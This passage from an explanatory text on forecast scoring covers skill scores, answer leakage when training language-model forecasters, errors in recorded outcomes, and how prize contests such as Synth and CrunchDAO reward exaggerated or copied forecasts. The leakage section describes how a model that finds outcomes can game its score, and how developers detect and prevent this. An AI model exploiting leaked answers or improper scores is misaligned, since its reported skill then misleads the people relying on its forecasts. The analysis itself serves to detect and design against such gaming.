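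A *skill score* compares a forecaster with a baseline on the same questions. The usual form is

skill = 1 − forecaster's CRPS / baseline's CRPS

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the baseline. If the baseline gives the right distribution for both questions, the honest forecaster gets a skill of zero whichever questions it chooses.

Computing this ratio separately for every question makes the score improper, as dividing by the outcome did earlier. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the baseline gives it 20%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by it gives the second case sixteen times as much weight. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 2.6%.

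Using the baseline's CRPS minus the forecaster's as the reward avoids this distortion, because the forecaster can't change the baseline's score as long as it has no control over the baseline. Summing these differences, with skipped questions scored as zero, also gives the forecaster a reason to answer every question on which it expects to beat the baseline. Averaging over only the answered questions would bring back the incentive to select questions, because the forecaster could raise its average by answering only the few with the largest expected advantage.

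### Leaked answers

A model that can find the outcome gets the best score by putting all its probability on it. Its CRPS is then zero. An honest forecaster's average CRPS can approach zero only if the outcomes are almost certain. A near-zero average on uncertain questions therefore calls for a search for leaks. (Single zeros are weaker evidence under the fair formula, which can give a zero to a wide ensemble.)

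A partial leak is harder to notice. In the standard normal example, reporting half the true spread raises the average score from 0.564 to 0.610. Leaked answers on 7.5% of the questions would bring it back to 0.564, so the average would not reveal the overconfidence. Leaks during training can also cause overconfidence, because the model learns to rely on evidence that gives away the answer and, after deployment, forecasts as if it still had such evidence.

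In their 2025 test of reinforcement learning, Turtel and colleagues describe several ways answers can leak into the training and testing of language-model forecasters. They gave the model news headlines from before each forecast date, but a search service can misdate an article, so they had another language model, OpenAI's o3, look for headlines that contained later information. They removed the affected questions from the test set.

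The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a developer collects resolved questions in June, a question such as "Will this happen before December?" has already resolved to yes if the event has happened, but is still open if it hasn't. The resolved questions of this form will therefore be mostly yeses. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they built the dataset.

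Repeated training can also leak answers. Turtel and colleagues report severe overfitting when the model saw past questions again after learning their outcomes. They therefore trained on each question once, in chronological order, and tested only on forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved. They don't measure how many answers would have leaked without these precautions.

In their later comparison of five scores, Turtel and colleagues also separated the forecaster from the *resolver*, the system that determines what happened. For a question about American tariffs on India, the forecaster received articles published up to 15 January 2026, and the resolver used later ones. The resolver had no access to the forecast. But removing later articles from the prompt can't remove facts that the model learned in its original training. The strongest test uses questions that nobody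 can answer yet, as the benchmark ForecastBench does.

For older questions, a simple check is to remove the supplied evidence. If a model's forecasts are still precise and correct, it probably already knew the answers. Comparing the model with a good human benchmark also helps. On the 1,265 questions in the 2025 test, prices on the prediction market Polymarket had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.190 for the best trained model and 0.202 for o1. A model that scored 0.02 on the same questions would more likely have seen the answers than beaten the market by so much.

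### Errors in the recorded outcome

Training on the CRPS teaches a model to predict the recorded value. That is the right target if the record itself matters, as in a contract that pays according to the reading at a particular weather station. If the true value matters instead, this is a problem because the model also learns the record's errors.

Suppose the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an instrument adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The recorded values then have a standard deviation of 1.12, and a model trained on them will forecast that wider distribution. Its 90% intervals will contain 93% of the true values. A correct forecast of the true value has an average CRPS of 0.633 when scored on the recorded values, slightly worse than the wider forecast's 0.631.

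Developers can correct for measurement error by adding the instrument's noise to the forecast before scoring it. For an ensemble, they draw a separate random error for each member and compute the CRPS of the noisy members against the record. They leave the noise out of the forecast that people use. If the error is independent and its distribution is known, the expected score is best when the forecast without noise matches the distribution of the true value. If the developer assumes too much noise, the model's forecasts will be too narrow.

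A *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather such as ERA5, can cause the opposite error. If it smooths out local extremes, so that its values have a spread of 0.8 where the real weather has a spread of 1, a model trained on it will make forecasts that are too narrow, and its 90% intervals will contain about 81% of the real values. Adding noise to the forecast before scoring would make this worse. The developer needs independent measurements, such as station readings left out of the reanalysis, to learn how the reanalysis differs from the real weather. A second correction can then convert the model's forecasts of the reanalysis into forecasts of the real weather.

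Small error rates matter most for rare events. Suppose an event happens in 1% of cases and the resolver gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. The record then contains the event in about 3% of cases, and a model trained on it will overstate the probability by a factor of three. If the error rate e is known, one can convert the model's probability p into the probability of a recorded yes,

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

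and score that instead. This matters when a language model resolves thousands of training questions automatically. A check of a random sample by hand can estimate the error rate, preferably separately for yeses and noes, because the two rates may differ.

Some records are incomplete but not wrong. If a gauge can measure only up to 100 and reads 100, the outcome was at least 100, which settles the yes/no question at every threshold below 100. The developer can integrate the squared gap over only those thresholds. For values rounded to whole numbers, the developer can use only the thresholds halfway between whole numbers. Both versions remain proper, but they don't score how the forecast spreads probability among outcomes that the record can't distinguish.

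### Prizes for the best score

In a contest with a single prize, forecasters try to maximise their chance of finishing first instead of their expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she believes has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 90% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%. The paper also cites Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), who found that forecasters typically report more extreme probabilities when they care about their rank.

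In a contest scored by the CRPS, a forecaster can exaggerate by reporting a narrower distribution. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and every rival reports the correct distribution. A forecaster who reports a slightly smaller spread beats all of them whenever the outcome is within about 0.83 of the mean, which happens about 60% of the time. Their average score is slightly worse, but they are much more likely to win than if they had reported the same distribution as everyone else.

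Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball, who modelled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. Choosing the best of many trained models on a small test set also favours risky forecasts, because a model that makes them is more likely to get the best score by luck.

Asking more questions doesn't always restore honesty. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, study a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others always say 50%. The informed forecaster wins more often if it moves its reports towards 50%. Suppose each event has a 90% chance. If the informed forecaster says 90%, it beats the others under the Brier score as long as fewer than 30% of the events fail to happen.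 If it says 70%, it wins as long as fewer than 40% fail to happen. Hedging lowers its expected score but protects its lead by making the score vary less, while weaker forecasters have reason to take risks. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be approximately honest if they are closely matched and sufficiently uncertain about each other's reports and the outcomes.

Witkowski and colleagues show that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honest reporting strictly best, and they propose a lottery instead. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is a half plus half the difference between their own score and their rival's. In the earlier example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time by honestly reporting 80% and 49.4% of the time by reporting 95%. The lottery preserves honesty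 because it subtracts the rival's score, whereas dividing each score by the sum of the scores would not preserve it.

A single lottery barely favours the better forecaster, so Witkowski and colleagues hold one for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of choosing the best forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but forecasters have an incentive to be honest only if information about one event doesn't change their beliefs about the others. For a CRPS contest, the outcomes also need a limited range so that the scores can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

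### A contest that pays by CRPS

Synth is a forecasting contest on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. The participants, called miners, submit 1,000 simulated price paths for assets such as bitcoin, gold and shares. According to Synth's documentation, the contest scores price changes over several intervals with the ordinary CRPS and adds up the results. It then replaces the worst 10% of scores with the score at the 90th percentile, subtracts the best score from each, and averages each miner's results over up to ten days. A miner's share of the payout is proportional to exp(−0.1 × average), so a lower average earns a larger share.

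The limit on bad scores weakens the penalty for risky forecasts. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and almost all miners report the correct distribution, which gives an average score of 0.564. Without the limit, a miner who reports half the true spread would average 0.610, which is worse. With the limit, that miner gets the others' score when the narrow forecast does worse than theirs and keeps its own score when it does better, so its average falls to 0.530. The advantage is probably smaller in practice because real miners' forecasts differ from each other. This calculation follows from the rules and isn't evidence that miners exploit them.

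The exponential payout also rewards variation, because a good result raises the payment by more than an equally bad one lowers it. If a miner's ten-day average has a standard deviation of 10, the variation is worth as much as improving the average by 5. A steeper payout strengthens this effect. In early 2025, the organisers changed the scoring after complaints that the reward curve was "too flat", according to Synth's *Miners Performance Commentary #3* (2025). That week, the lead changed as bitcoin's volatility rose and fell, and different miners dominated for short periods. Miners who specialised in different market conditions would produce this pattern, but it doesn't establish that they misreported their beliefs.

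The evidence of duplicate entries is better. TAO Daily's *Synth’s Weighted Metamodel Turns Model Diversity into Smarter and More Reliable Forecasting* describes clusters of more than ten miners with nearly identical forecasts, often run by the same operator. A few operators received much of the reward. Copying is attractive because under the payout formula every copy of a good forecast earns its own share. In response, Synth gives less weight to redundant miners when it combines forecasts into a product for users. TAO Daily says this makes copying unprofitable, but the payout formula in Synth's documentation contains no penalty for similarity.

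CrunchDAO's *Synth* describes a second contest, in which players build forecasting models that CrunchDAO combines and enters into Synth. In each round, the best CRPS receives 1, the worst 5% receive 0, and the rest fall in between. Missing forecasts get the round's worst CRPS, which discourages players from skipping difficult periods. But the rescaling depends on the outcome, so it can distort honest forecasts in the same way as a skill score calculated for each question. Only the top four players at each forecast horizon share the prize, and each player may run two models, so a player can enter one cautious model and one risky one. CrunchDAO has paused these rewards because Synth removed CrunchDAO's miners, and it plans to return once the models forecast better over 24 hours.

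Organisers could pay each operator once, in proportion to a fixed baseline's CRPS minus the operator's own. This would remove the incentives to copy and to gamble, but it would also spread the money over many mediocre forecasts, which is one reason organisers prefer a few large prizes.
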